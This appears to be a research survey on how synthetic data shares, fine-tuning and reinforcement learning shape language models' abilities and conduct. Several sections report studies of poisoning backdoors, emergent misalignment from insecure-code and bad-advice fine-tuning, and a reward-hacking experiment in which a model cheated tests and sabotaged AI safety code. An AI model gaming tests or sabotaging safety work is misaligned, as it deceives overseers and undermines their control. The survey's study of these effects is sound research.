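Changing half of a corpus can affect a model less than changing 1% of it. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained models, most with 1.2 billion parameters, on 21 billion tokens each. They varied the share of rephrased web text from 10% to 90% and averaged each model's scores on 12 standard benchmarks. At every share, the average stayed above 13.8, the score of the best web corpus they had tested. It peaked at 16.8 when 60% to 80% of the tokens were rephrased text. If rephrased text counts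 as 0% human, the human share could therefore fall from 90% to 10% and the average would change by no more than 3 points.

Most of the benefit may come from the first small addition of synthetic text. Niklaus and colleagues usually mixed their rephrased text with a set of educational web pages that scores 11.8 when used alone. If they also used it here, making 10% of the mix synthetic raised the score by at least 2 points, and increasing that share by another 50 to 70 percentage points raised the score by at most 3 more.

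The style of the rephrasing mattered more than its share. With half of the tokens synthetic, a prompt that turned web pages into mathematical word problems gave a score of 15.3, and one that extracted knowledge into textbook-like passages gave 11.8. That 3.5-point difference is larger than any the sweep could have produced. Using a rephrasing model larger than about a billion parameters generally made little difference.

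Scores on individual tests can change more than the average, however. When the researchers rephrased text as tables, scores on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, rose almost 19 points over the web baseline, while scores on HellaSwag, which tests everyday common sense, fell from 9.3 to 7.7. Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge that some of the benefit could come from synthetic text resembling the benchmarks' format. Even so, the effects of these large shares depend on what the text contains and which skill the test measures.

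For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models, testing rephrased web pages and model-generated textbooks separately. Models trained only on rephrased pages learned no faster than those trained on natural web text, while models trained only on the textbooks were noticeably worse at predicting text in many subjects, especially when the corpus was small. Both corpora are 100% synthetic by token count, but rephrased pages keep the variety of what people wrote about, while a model writing textbooks has to supply that variety itself.

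Kang and colleagues found that the best share of rephrased text tended towards 30%, about half the share that Niklaus and colleagues found. Part of the difference probably arises because Kang and colleagues measured how well models predicted held-out text, whereas Niklaus and colleagues used benchmark questions, which often resemble rephrased text. A developer therefore has to decide what the model should be good at before choosing the right synthetic share.

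### Competing examples

The training objective helps explain why 250 documents can be enough. Suppose a phrase appears in n documents that continue one way and m documents that continue another. If the model gives the first continuation a probability p, its total loss at that point is

−n log p − m log(1 − p)

and the loss is lowest when

p = n / (n + m)

This formula includes only documents that contain the phrase, so the size of the corpus doesn't matter. If the phrase occurs in 250 planted documents and nowhere else, the best value of p is 250 / 250, or 100%, whether the corpus has 12 billion tokens or 260 billion. If another 10,000 documents used the phrase normally, the best value would be 250 / 10,250, or 2.4%.

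This formula is only a sketch, because it leaves out that models generalize between phrases and need enough updates to learn anything. It can't explain why 250 documents worked and 100 didn't. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models also learn more from each example, which could offset some of the dilution. But the formula does explain why adding unrelated text is a poor way to dilute a behavior.

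Fine-tuning experiments fit this account fairly well. Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 examples and replaced some of the insecure code with secure answers to similar requests. The model was mildly misaligned when 75% of the answers were insecure. For health advice, 25% bad answers were enough. The good examples competed directly with the bad ones in both cases. Below these levels, the researchers found little or no misalignment with their standard questions.

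Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, instead diluted insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the usual questions in two ways, either plainly or with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string:

| Model | Plain questions, up to 90% insecure code | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
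| GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The conversations seem to have taught the models how to behave in conversation but not in settings that looked like code. When conversations made up a tenth of the mix, that was enough to make the models' answers to plain questions look safe. But a mix with only 5% insecure code still led to some misaligned answers when the prompt asked for Python. In GPT-4o, raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% increased the rate of misaligned answers in the Python format by less than 3 percentage points.

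A second experiment, using recipes, supports the same point. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set in which the fish recipes, 20% of the total, all contained poison and the other recipes were all safe. The set therefore had no safe fish recipes to compete with the dangerous ones. The model never gave a misaligned answer to ordinary questions, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip.

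The format of the data affects how far a lesson spreads. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. On average, the less effective format produced about half as much misalignment as the other. They could also predict which questions would bring out misalignment by measuring how close each question was to the training data in the untrained model's internal representation. Closer questions produced worse answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. This suggests that the relevant competition is between examples the model represents similarly, which may not be those a person would group together.

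Response length matters too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once, but this was mainly because the good and bad data differed in response length. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that some harmful examples cause much more misalignment than others and that the worst ones differ from model to model, so even a perfect count of bad examples would only roughly indicate their effect.

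### A consistent lesson in varied text

In each small set that changed behavior, the documents all showed the same pattern. Every document with the trigger ended in gibberish, and every positive document from Tice and colleagues showed an AI choosing well. With thousands of documents for each question, the model had many chances to learn the pattern and few examples that contradicted it.

The wording doesn't also have to be consistent. Renduchintala and Bhatia varied the genre and vocabulary of their added text, so the grammatical pattern was the main thing that stayed constant. Uniform wording can harm a model's general ability. Niklaus and colleagues compared word problems written by two small models, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2. In a sample from each, all of Qwen 3's outputs included both a problem and a solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had complete solutions. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's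 text performed better. In a larger sample, more than three quarters of Qwen 3's outputs began with the same word, and the researchers think this repetition left the model trained on them with less to learn.

Variety in bad training data may also make it affect more of a model's behavior. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that spreading a fixed amount of bad data across more topics strengthened its effect. This result is for one model, but it fits the fish experiment. A model can learn a topic-specific rule from bad examples on a single topic, but a general rule better accounts for examples from many topics.

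### When the data appears

Fine-tuning data also has the advantage of coming later than pretraining text. Tice and colleagues tested the effect of timing by adding their positive documents at different stages. In one version, they added 500 million tokens of them in the last 1% of base-model training, or about 0.09% of all tokens. After fine-tuning, this model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, nearly as low as the 13.2% for a model that had received ten times as much positive text throughout training.

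Later training can also undo the effects of earlier training, in ways that the token share alone gives no reason to expect. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment score fell almost to zero. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened their pretraining backdoors, and that the backdoors did not survive post-training.

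But late data doesn't always override early data. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same later training, including about 4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with positive documents. The model that had seen more stories about bad AI at first behaved worse than the ordinary one but ended up better, perhaps because those stories made bad behavior easier to recognize and train away.

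Souly and colleagues saw another odd effect of order. A very small set of planted examples worked at the start of fine-tuning but failed at the end, where larger sets worked well. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on insecure code and then on examples of good conversation. Even after 10,000 of these examples, the model still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python format, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Giving later tokens a higher weight would miss effects like these.

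Within a fine-tuning run, emergent misalignment tends to appear after the model has learned the task. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during training and looked for the last one before a model became measurably misaligned. By that checkpoint, the models had learned, on average, 93% of the task of writing insecure code. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that checkpoint after 8 of 40 updates. It became measurably misaligned during the remaining updates, even though they used the same kind of data.

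### Whether narrow results say anything about general conduct

Even if all of these results are right, they may not matter for how a model usually behaves. A backdoor triggered by a phrase that no user types has no effect on ordinary conversations. In one of Souly and colleagues' tests, a backdoored model differed from the original by at most one percentage point on each of seven standard benchmarks. The researchers also say that they studied only a narrow set of behaviors and that more complex ones might need more data. Although these experiments show that a model can easily learn an exception, they don't show that 250 documents could change its usual behavior.

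Emergent misalignment is a weaker answer to this objection than it seems, even though the model misbehaves on topics it was never trained to misbehave on. Most replies remained harmless in the original experiment, and Li and colleagues found that the damage faded with distance from the training data. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026), researchers diluted misaligned models by merging them with harmless ones, and the general misalignment faded before the narrow habit the models had been trained on. If that holds more widely, a large amount of ordinary data would remove the general effect first.

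The measurements are uncertain too. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested 8 models fine-tuned on 13 datasets and scored 8 behaviors separately, including deception, flattery and dangerous advice. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ widely on individual behaviors. A single rate also depends on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the score that counts as misaligned. We therefore can't predict much about what a model will do from a report that 6,000 examples made it "6% misaligned".

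Tice and colleagues offer better evidence that a small share can affect conduct, since their models improved on questions with no matching documents. But the models were small and trained without RL, and the test asked them to choose between two written actions. A model that picks the honest answer in such a test might still cheat on a long programming task. The positive documents also failed to protect models from emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar failure in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Its researchers trained the model on about 56,000 documents, or about 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) as compatible with good behavior. The model still became more generally misaligned after it learned to cheat.

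Ordinary fine-tuning is a harder case for the skeptic. Tice and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for it, about 0.7% of all the tokens their models had been trained on by the end of that stage. Yet fine-tuning turns a base model into an assistant, which is about as general as a change in behavior can be.

The effect of so little data probably depends on what the model has already learned. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature that had become much more active in misaligned versions of GPT-4o. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. The feature was already more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the researchers' questions detected no misalignment at that level. On this account, the model had already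 learned what a villain is like during pretraining, so the insecure code didn't have to teach it.

Li and colleagues dispute part of this explanation. They found that a fine-tuned model's behavior depended on how close a question was to the fine-tuning data, but the behavior of a model instructed to act as an evil character did not. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not simply a change of character. Either way, fine-tuning would have much less prior learning to build on in an untrained network, so the fine-tuning examples' tiny share of the tokens doesn't measure everything that contributed to the behavior.

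### What a token share can predict

A token share is most useful for predicting abilities that all kinds of text help to teach. Niklaus and colleagues found that models trained only on synthetic text did worse on tests of everyday language than models that also saw ordinary web text. A very low share of ordinary web text is therefore a reason to expect a model to be weak at everyday language. An intermediate share predicts little unless we also know what the synthetic text contains, because changing the rephrasing prompt can matter more than changing the share by tens of percentage points.

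For a particular behavior, a better denominator is the text about similar situations. Tice and colleagues' filter flagged about 46.5 billion of the 500 billion pretraining tokens as related to AI or to hostile nonhuman characters. Their 5 billion tokens about well-behaved AI were 1% of the corpus but about 10% of this related text (5 / 51.5). Their share must have been higher in passages where an AI makes a high-stakes decision, because much of the flagged text was general discussion of AI. A change from 45% to 9% is less surprising when the share is measured against those passages.

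Such a share is harder to calculate, because someone has to decide which documents resemble the situation, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that the model may group them differently. Anyone reporting it also needs to give the number of examples and where in training they appear. Without that information, the 46% synthetic share of Nemotron 3 Ultra and the near-zero share of MAI-Base-1 are a poor basis for predicting which model will act more like a person. A few thousand fine-tuning examples could easily affect that more than trillions of rephrased web tokens.

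## Does reinforcement learning add behavior or select what pretraining supplied?

A few thousand fine-tuning examples can change a model a great deal because they build on what it learned in pretraining. RL may work the same way. If RL only makes a base model more likely to produce solutions it can already produce, a developer could spend most of its compute on RL and still get a model whose abilities come mainly from human text. A large RL share of compute would be better evidence of RL's influence if RL led to methods that the base model practically never uses.

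### The pass@k test

The usual way to look for new abilities is to give the base model many attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves one in 20% of its attempts and the other in 2%. After RL, it solves the easier problem in 90% of its attempts and never solves the harder one.

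| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11% | 62% | almost 100% |
| After RL | 45% | 50% | 50% |

A user who asks once is four times as likely to get a correct answer from the RL-trained model as from the base model. But RL added no ability that the base model lacked, and the RL-trained model can no longer solve the harder problem.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. In mathematics, it compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions that other groups had released. The RL-trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In a training run done for the paper,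 pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

A model with hundreds of attempts might guess the right number. To check, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The base model had answered 25 of them correctly, and for 24 of those, at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. The pattern was the same in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass all the tests by luck.

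A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 solved clearly more problems than its base model at every k. On this evidence, imitating a stronger model can expand the range of problems a model can solve, while RL of this kind can't. But R1 may have learned some of that reasoning through its own RL.

Later work on small models supports the selection view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *Select and Improve* (2026) controlled which strategies a model knew before RL by fine-tuning it on solutions that used forward reasoning, backward reasoning or a mixture of the two. With only one strategy, accuracy on harder problems stopped improving at about 60% for forward reasoning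 and 50% for backward reasoning. A model that knew both did better because RL taught it which one suited each type of problem, but it did not develop a third strategy.

### How much of the model RL changes

If RL mostly selects existing behavior, it shouldn't need to change much of the model. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after RL or related training on preferences. This training left between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters effectively unchanged (86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero), while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Repeating two of the RL runs while updating only the parameters that had changed the first time produced nearly the same models as the first runs.

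R1-Zero has 671 billion parameters, so changing 14% of them means changing about 94 billion numbers. The changes also reached nearly every layer and were not confined to a few directions within each layer. Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that so few parameters change because the model trains on text much like what it already writes, which requires only small adjustments. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful attempts also changed few parameters, even though it is a form of imitation. The sparsity may therefore depend more on who wrote the training text than on whether the model learned anything new.

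Experiments with very small adapters test how much change is necessary. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, froze a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and let RL adjust only a handful of numbers. Each number controls the strength of a fixed random pattern of changes spread through the network. These are the average scores on six mathematics tests:

| Numbers that RL could adjust | Average score |
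|---|---|
| None | 40.3 |
| 13 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 |

Adjusting thirteen numbers, which take up 26 bytes, was enough for two thirds of the improvement. It is very hard to see how 26 bytes could contain a new method of doing mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer answers. The content of pretraining seems to matter too, since Llama models needed about ten times as many adjustable numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. The experiments cover only mathematics, and the researchers say the result may not hold in other fields.

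### Information in a reward

*LoRA Without Regret*, by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines, reports that in RL, training the smallest standard adapter worked as well as training the full model. The adapter had about 3 million parameters, and the model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Schulman and colleagues had predicted that RL would need little capacity. They explain that the reward adds only about one bit of information per rollout, though a rollout may be thousands of tokens long.

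The exact limit depends on how predictable the result is. If a model succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward carries at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits on average. In supervised learning, where the model sees the right answer, it can learn up to −log₂ p bits. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares the two in *bits per sample*, using an answer one token long:

| Chance of success | Told pass or fail | Shown the right answer |
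|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 0.01% | 0.0015 bits | 13.3 bits |

A model that almost always fails therefore learns almost nothing from another failure. Dwarkesh thinks this explains why RL mostly brings out abilities that a model already has. If pretraining hasn't raised the chance of success to a reasonable level, the model learns very little from RL.

Over a whole training run, RL rewards carry far less information than pretraining text. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million rollouts. At one bit each, the rewards carried no more than 5.3 million bits. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord estimates that a token offers about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining. Ten trillion tokens would then offer 30 trillion bits, more than 5 million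 times as much as R1-Zero's rewards. Yet RL took nearly 4% as much compute as pretraining.

Both figures are upper limits, as Ord points out, and a model may learn much less. Developers can also give partial credit. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the report on a model with about a trillion parameters, describes using a grader to compare the attempts in a group so that rewards carry more information than a pass or fail. But Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from even a finely graded score.

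A commenter on Byrnes's essay raised a better objection, that a few bits can greatly change behavior. A single bit could determine whether a model admits its mistakes or hides them, while a hundred bits of pretraining might encode the exact wording of a forum comment. The 26 bytes in the adapter experiment are 208 bits, enough to distinguish about 4 × 10⁶² versions of the model.

A model also does a lot of computation between rewards, and this affects what it learns. The result of a game between equal opponents carries about one bit of information, yet self-play helped AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, find the famous move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol. The information argument is a good reason to expect RL to need a capable starting model, but it doesn't show that RL can only select behavior that pretraining supplied.

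Ord expects RL to make models very good at the tasks developers train them on, but to improve them less across unrelated subjects than larger pretraining runs used to. If so, RL could have a large influence on a model's coding and almost none on its fashion advice.

### Combining known steps into new methods

Failing in 1,024 attempts doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average has less than a 10% chance of succeeding at all in 1,024. The better experiments therefore use tasks where researchers know exactly what pretraining contained.

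In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) invented a language of letters with fixed replacement rules. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". They pretrained a small model on random chains of single replacements, some of which shortened the string while others lengthened it. RL then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to the correct letter. Answers could be at most 256 tokens long, which was too short to solve the harder problems by applying one rule at a time.

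On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 test problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts, though it had trained only on easier ones. It had learned to combine rules. With the two rules above, for example, it could turn "bae" straight into "a", a kind of step that did not appear in pretraining.

The researchers compared RL with a simpler method in which the model imitates its own successful attempts. Imitation improved faster at first, then stalled, and it produced many invalid shortcuts. The advantage formula explains the difference. Suppose n of G attempts succeed, and a certain step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Adding up the advantages of the attempts that contain the step shows that RL pushes its frequency in proportion to

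k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, a valid shortcut might appear in 3 of the 4 successes and 3 of the 12 failures. The fraction of successes containing it minus the fraction of failures containing it is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the shortcut becomes more common. For an invalid step that appears in 2 of the successes and 9 of the failures, the difference is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so it becomes less common. Imitating only the successes would reinforce both the shortcut and the invalid step.

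Pretraining still determined what RL could find. In one version, the pretraining data contained about as many shortening steps, but fewer of them were consecutive, and RL then found far fewer valid shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that pretraining supplies the ingredients and RL builds procedures from them.

They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. Before RL, it rarely solved problems that were too long for the step-by-step method, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. It also used one type of shortcut that it had never needed in training. But these problems were hard only because the answers had to be short. With a higher token limit, the original model might have solved many of them one step at a time. RL did produce a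 new method, but it was a shorter way to find answers that the original model may already have been able to find.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a stronger case, in which training with RL in stages raised a model's success rate to 100% on a family of synthetic problems meant to require unfamiliar strategies. According to Shen and colleagues, the same work includes problems on which RL failed outright. More training can help on familiar tasks too. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that one run seemed to have stopped improving but gained another 11 percentage points of accuracy over 2,000 further steps, even when the researchers ignored formatting errors.

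RL can also get stuck when a model never solves a problem, since a group of failed attempts produces no update. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary RL lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then added a step before RL. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems at the edge of what the model could do and fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions. Average pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the base models. They also changed which problems RL used, so the 60 or so solutions may not account for the whole gain. But the result suggests that a little imitation can supply the first successes RL needs, in which case it would be misleading to attribute the new ability to RL alone.

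### Long tasks

Yue and colleagues mostly tested problems that a model answers in one go. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports the opposite result for models that use tools over several rounds. The RL-trained model's lead over its base model grew with the number of attempts. The paper's explanation still sounds like selection, because RL had shifted the model towards the existing strategies that more often led to a correct answer. The main improvement was in how the model used the information it retrieved.

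Selecting better steps can produce a new ability. If a task has 100 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task about once in 38,000 attempts. If RL raises that figure to 99%, the model will finish in 37% of attempts. RL has only made an already common choice more common at each step, but someone testing the base model would probably never have seen it complete the task.

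For long tasks, the answer depends on whether we look at individual steps or whole rollouts. If we look at steps to find out where a model learned its coding techniques, the answer is mostly pretraining. But what an agent can do when left alone for a day depends on the whole rollout, and there RL may make the difference between almost never succeeding and often succeeding.

### The chess study

Shen and colleagues studied chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters. Because chess has a limited number of legal moves, they could examine individual decisions by comparing the probability of each legal move before and after RL. They sorted their puzzles into five levels of difficulty.

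If RL only sharpened the model's preferences, the new probabilities would follow

π_RL(a) ∝ π_SFT(a)^α

where a is a move, π_SFT is the model after supervised fine-tuning and α is greater than 1. Squaring the probabilities, for example, would favor whatever the model already preferred. The formula was right on average but fitted only moderately well, because RL changed some positions far more than others.

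On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often promoted a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often raised the probability of a wrong move the model already ranked first, while the correct move stayed out of the top three. This helps explain why pass@1 improved steadily while pass@16 barely changed in all but the smallest of the four models compared, and sometimes fell slightly.

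Shen and colleagues describe the promoted moves as nearly absent before RL and take this as evidence that RL does more than sharpen existing behavior. But a move with a 4% probability will appear at least once in 16 attempts about half the time. Yue and colleagues could reasonably say that RL selected such a move from those the model already produced. The study also uses the fine-tuned model as its baseline, so it doesn't show that the moves were equally rare after pretraining.

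The study is more useful on how to divide compute. The researchers fitted this formula to their results:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt. L is the model's loss on human games, N is its number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, C_RL is the RL compute, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. Better pretraining helps in two ways, because a lower loss raises f and more tokens raise g, the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

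The researchers used the fitted formula to predict the best split at many budgets. The predicted best RL share rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million, and their actual runs showed a similar trend. Even at the upper end, predicting human moves would take around 70% of the compute. The best split also depends on the goal, because extra pretraining was often better for raising pass@16.

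A rising RL share doesn't show that RL discovers new behavior either. Pretraining has diminishing returns, so a developer with a growing budget should eventually put more into RL even if RL only selects existing behavior. Shen and colleagues warn against treating their numbers as predictions for language models, which have far larger vocabularies and much less exact ways of checking answers. But they found that pretraining loss also predicted results after RL in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics.

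### Misalignment learned from reward hacking

Concern about RL is often more about a model's conduct than its ability to solve puzzles. The best-known experiment on conduct is in Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending a program early so that it appears to have passed. They then ran RL on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training where such tricks worked.

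At about the same time as the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in other ways. It cooperated with malicious characters in test scenarios. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time, although nothing in its training had rewarded sabotage.

The tricks came from text, so RL selected them. The wider misconduct probably drew on pretraining too. When the researchers told the model during RL that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated just as much, but the other misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%. The rewards were the same in both cases, but this permission changed what cheating implied about the kind of system that does it. A model can only have learned such associations from what it had read.

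This weakens the hope that a model will stay safe if RL only selects from what pretraining supplied. Human writing contains plenty of saboteurs, and even an ordinary reward, such as one for passing tests, can make a model more like them. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose tasks vulnerable to them. But it does show that RL can greatly change a model's behavior without teaching it anything that people hadn't already written about.

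### RL at frontier scale in 2026

RL's dependence on a good starting point is the finding most likely to hold for today's largest models. It appears in the letter puzzles, in chess and in the difference between Qwen and Llama. It also fits the largest public study of RL compute. Khatri and colleagues ran RL on an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 chip-hours, and found that a much larger model trained the same way had a considerably higher performance ceiling. However, they measured the average success rate, which would rise whether RL was selecting existing behavior or discovering new behavior.

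The information gap should also last. At one bit per rollout, a developer would need 30 trillion rollouts to match the information in 10 trillion pretraining tokens. More detailed rewards could cut that number severalfold without changing the conclusion.

Yue and colleagues' main result may not still hold for frontier models. They tested models with at most 32 billion parameters, trained mostly on short problems with a single answer, and they named larger RL runs and multi-step tasks as possible ways past the limit they had found. Developers have since tried both. Cursor put most of Composer 2.5's compute into training after the base model, and *MiMo-V2.6* reports substantial gains from scaling up RL on complex agent tasks. Such gains don't show that the models learned new methods, but on long tasks the base model's chance of success can be so small that pass@k at any practical k would miss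 it. The small studies of sparse updates and tiny adapters are also weak evidence about these runs, since learning to finish a day's work may require changing the model more than learning to answer word problems does.

Many developers now include reasoning written by RL-trained models in pretraining or fine-tuning, although Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 with RL without first giving it such reasoning. If a model learns a method from such reasoning and RL later brings it out, a pass@k test will count this as selection, even if an earlier model first found the method through RL. The test can show that a behavior was present before the latest round of RL, but not that it came from people.

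For most individual steps, the evidence favors the view that RL selects behavior pretraining supplied. But RL probably creates abilities over long sequences of steps, using parts from pretraining to do what the base model couldn't do in practice. A developer could check this by giving the pre-RL checkpoint the same long tasks, tools and token limits as the final model, with as many attempts as practical. It should compare individual steps as well as finished tasks, because a base model that never completes a task may still get nearly every step right.

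## Can influence be divided into shares at all?

If RL builds long tasks out of steps that pretraining supplied, the finished ability depends on both stages, and it isn't obvious how much of it to credit to either one. Suppose a developer trains four versions of a model and gives them the same test, scored from 0 to 100:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Pretraining on human text only | 10 |
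| RL only | 0 |
| Both | 80 |

These numbers are invented, but the zero for RL alone is realistic because a model with random parameters almost never earns a reward. Shen and colleagues say that learning from experience alone is not yet practical for language models.

One way to divide the 80 points is to credit the stages in the order they happened, which gives pretraining the first 10 points and RL the other 70. Another is to credit pretraining with what it adds to a model that already has RL. The score then goes from 0 to 80, so pretraining gets everything. A third method, leave-one-out, removes each stage in turn from the full training and measures how far the score drops. The two drops add up to 150 points, so they have to be rescaled to give percentages. The *Shapley value*, from game theory, averages what a stage adds over every possible order.

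| Method | Pretraining's credit | RL's credit | Pretraining's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining first | 10 − 0 = 10 | 80 − 10 = 70 | 10 / 80 = 12.5% |
| Pretraining last | 80 − 0 = 80 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 80 / 80 = 100% |
| Normalized leave-one-out | 80 − 0 = 80 | 80 − 10 = 70 | 80 / 150 = 53% |
| Shapley value | (10 + 80) / 2 = 45 | (70 + 0) / 2 = 35 | 45 / 80 = 56% |

More testing wouldn't tell us which share is right, because we already know all four scores. The methods disagree because the stages interact. With v for the score, the size of the interaction is

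v(both) − v(pretraining) − v(RL) + v(none) = 80 − 10 − 0 + 0 = 70

so 70 of the 80 points appear only when a model has had both stages. If pretraining alone scored 50 and RL alone scored 30, the interaction would be zero and every method would give pretraining 62.5%.

Two training stages can interact on one scale but not on another. Suppose a model succeeds 1% of the time untrained, 10% with pretraining, 5% with RL and 50% with both. In percentage points, the interaction is 36, the amount by which the combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains. Pretraining's share of the combined gain is then 18% if we credit it first and 92% if we credit it last. On a logarithmic scale the interaction disappears, because pretraining multiplies the success rate by ten and RL by five in either order. Pretraining's share is then log 10 / log 50, or 59%.

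Shares can also go above 100%. If a pretrained model scored 60 on a trivia test and RL lowered the score to 50, crediting each stage in order of training would give pretraining a share of 60 / 50, or 120%.

### Interaction in real training

The choice of method matters when the parts of training affect each other, as Microsoft AI found for pretraining data. Some datasets complement each other and some can replace each other, so its researchers say that nobody can measure a dataset's usefulness independently of the rest of the mixture. They test each dataset both by training a model from scratch on a mixture that is half new data and by varying the data within the full mixture at several model sizes.

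Even deciding which text belongs to a dataset can require ranking the datasets. When Microsoft finds near-copies of a document in two datasets, it keeps the copy in the dataset it ranks higher. A change to one dataset can therefore take text away from another, and both can seem to change in value even though the corpus contains nothing new.

In the clearest example, a code-heavy pretraining mix overtook a science-heavy one on a science test midway through training. Both runs used models with 23 billion active parameters and differed only in how they weighted their data sources. Someone measuring the influence of the extra science text would have found that it raised the score a quarter of the way through training but lowered it by the end.

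Microsoft's experiment concerns sources within pretraining, whereas *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) tests how pretraining and RL interact, using models with 100 million parameters. Its arithmetic problems could present the same calculation as a story about zoo animals or about a school. One setting was common in pretraining, with problems of up to 20 operations. The other appeared only in two-operation problems, and the researchers varied how many of these the model saw. Every model then had the same RL, with half of the problems in the rarer setting.

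When the rarer setting made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, RL failed to teach the models to solve harder problems in it. At 1%, RL worked even on problems with 20 operations. The same RL therefore had anywhere from almost no influence on this skill to a great deal, depending on the pretraining data. In another experiment, pretraining partly replaced RL. On problems no harder than those covered in pretraining, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128.

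Shen and colleagues' mathematics model, like their chess models, gained more from RL after longer pretraining. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that the success of RL early in pretraining depended mainly on the composition of the pretraining data rather than the size of the model, though the study's data contained more mathematics than a typical web corpus.

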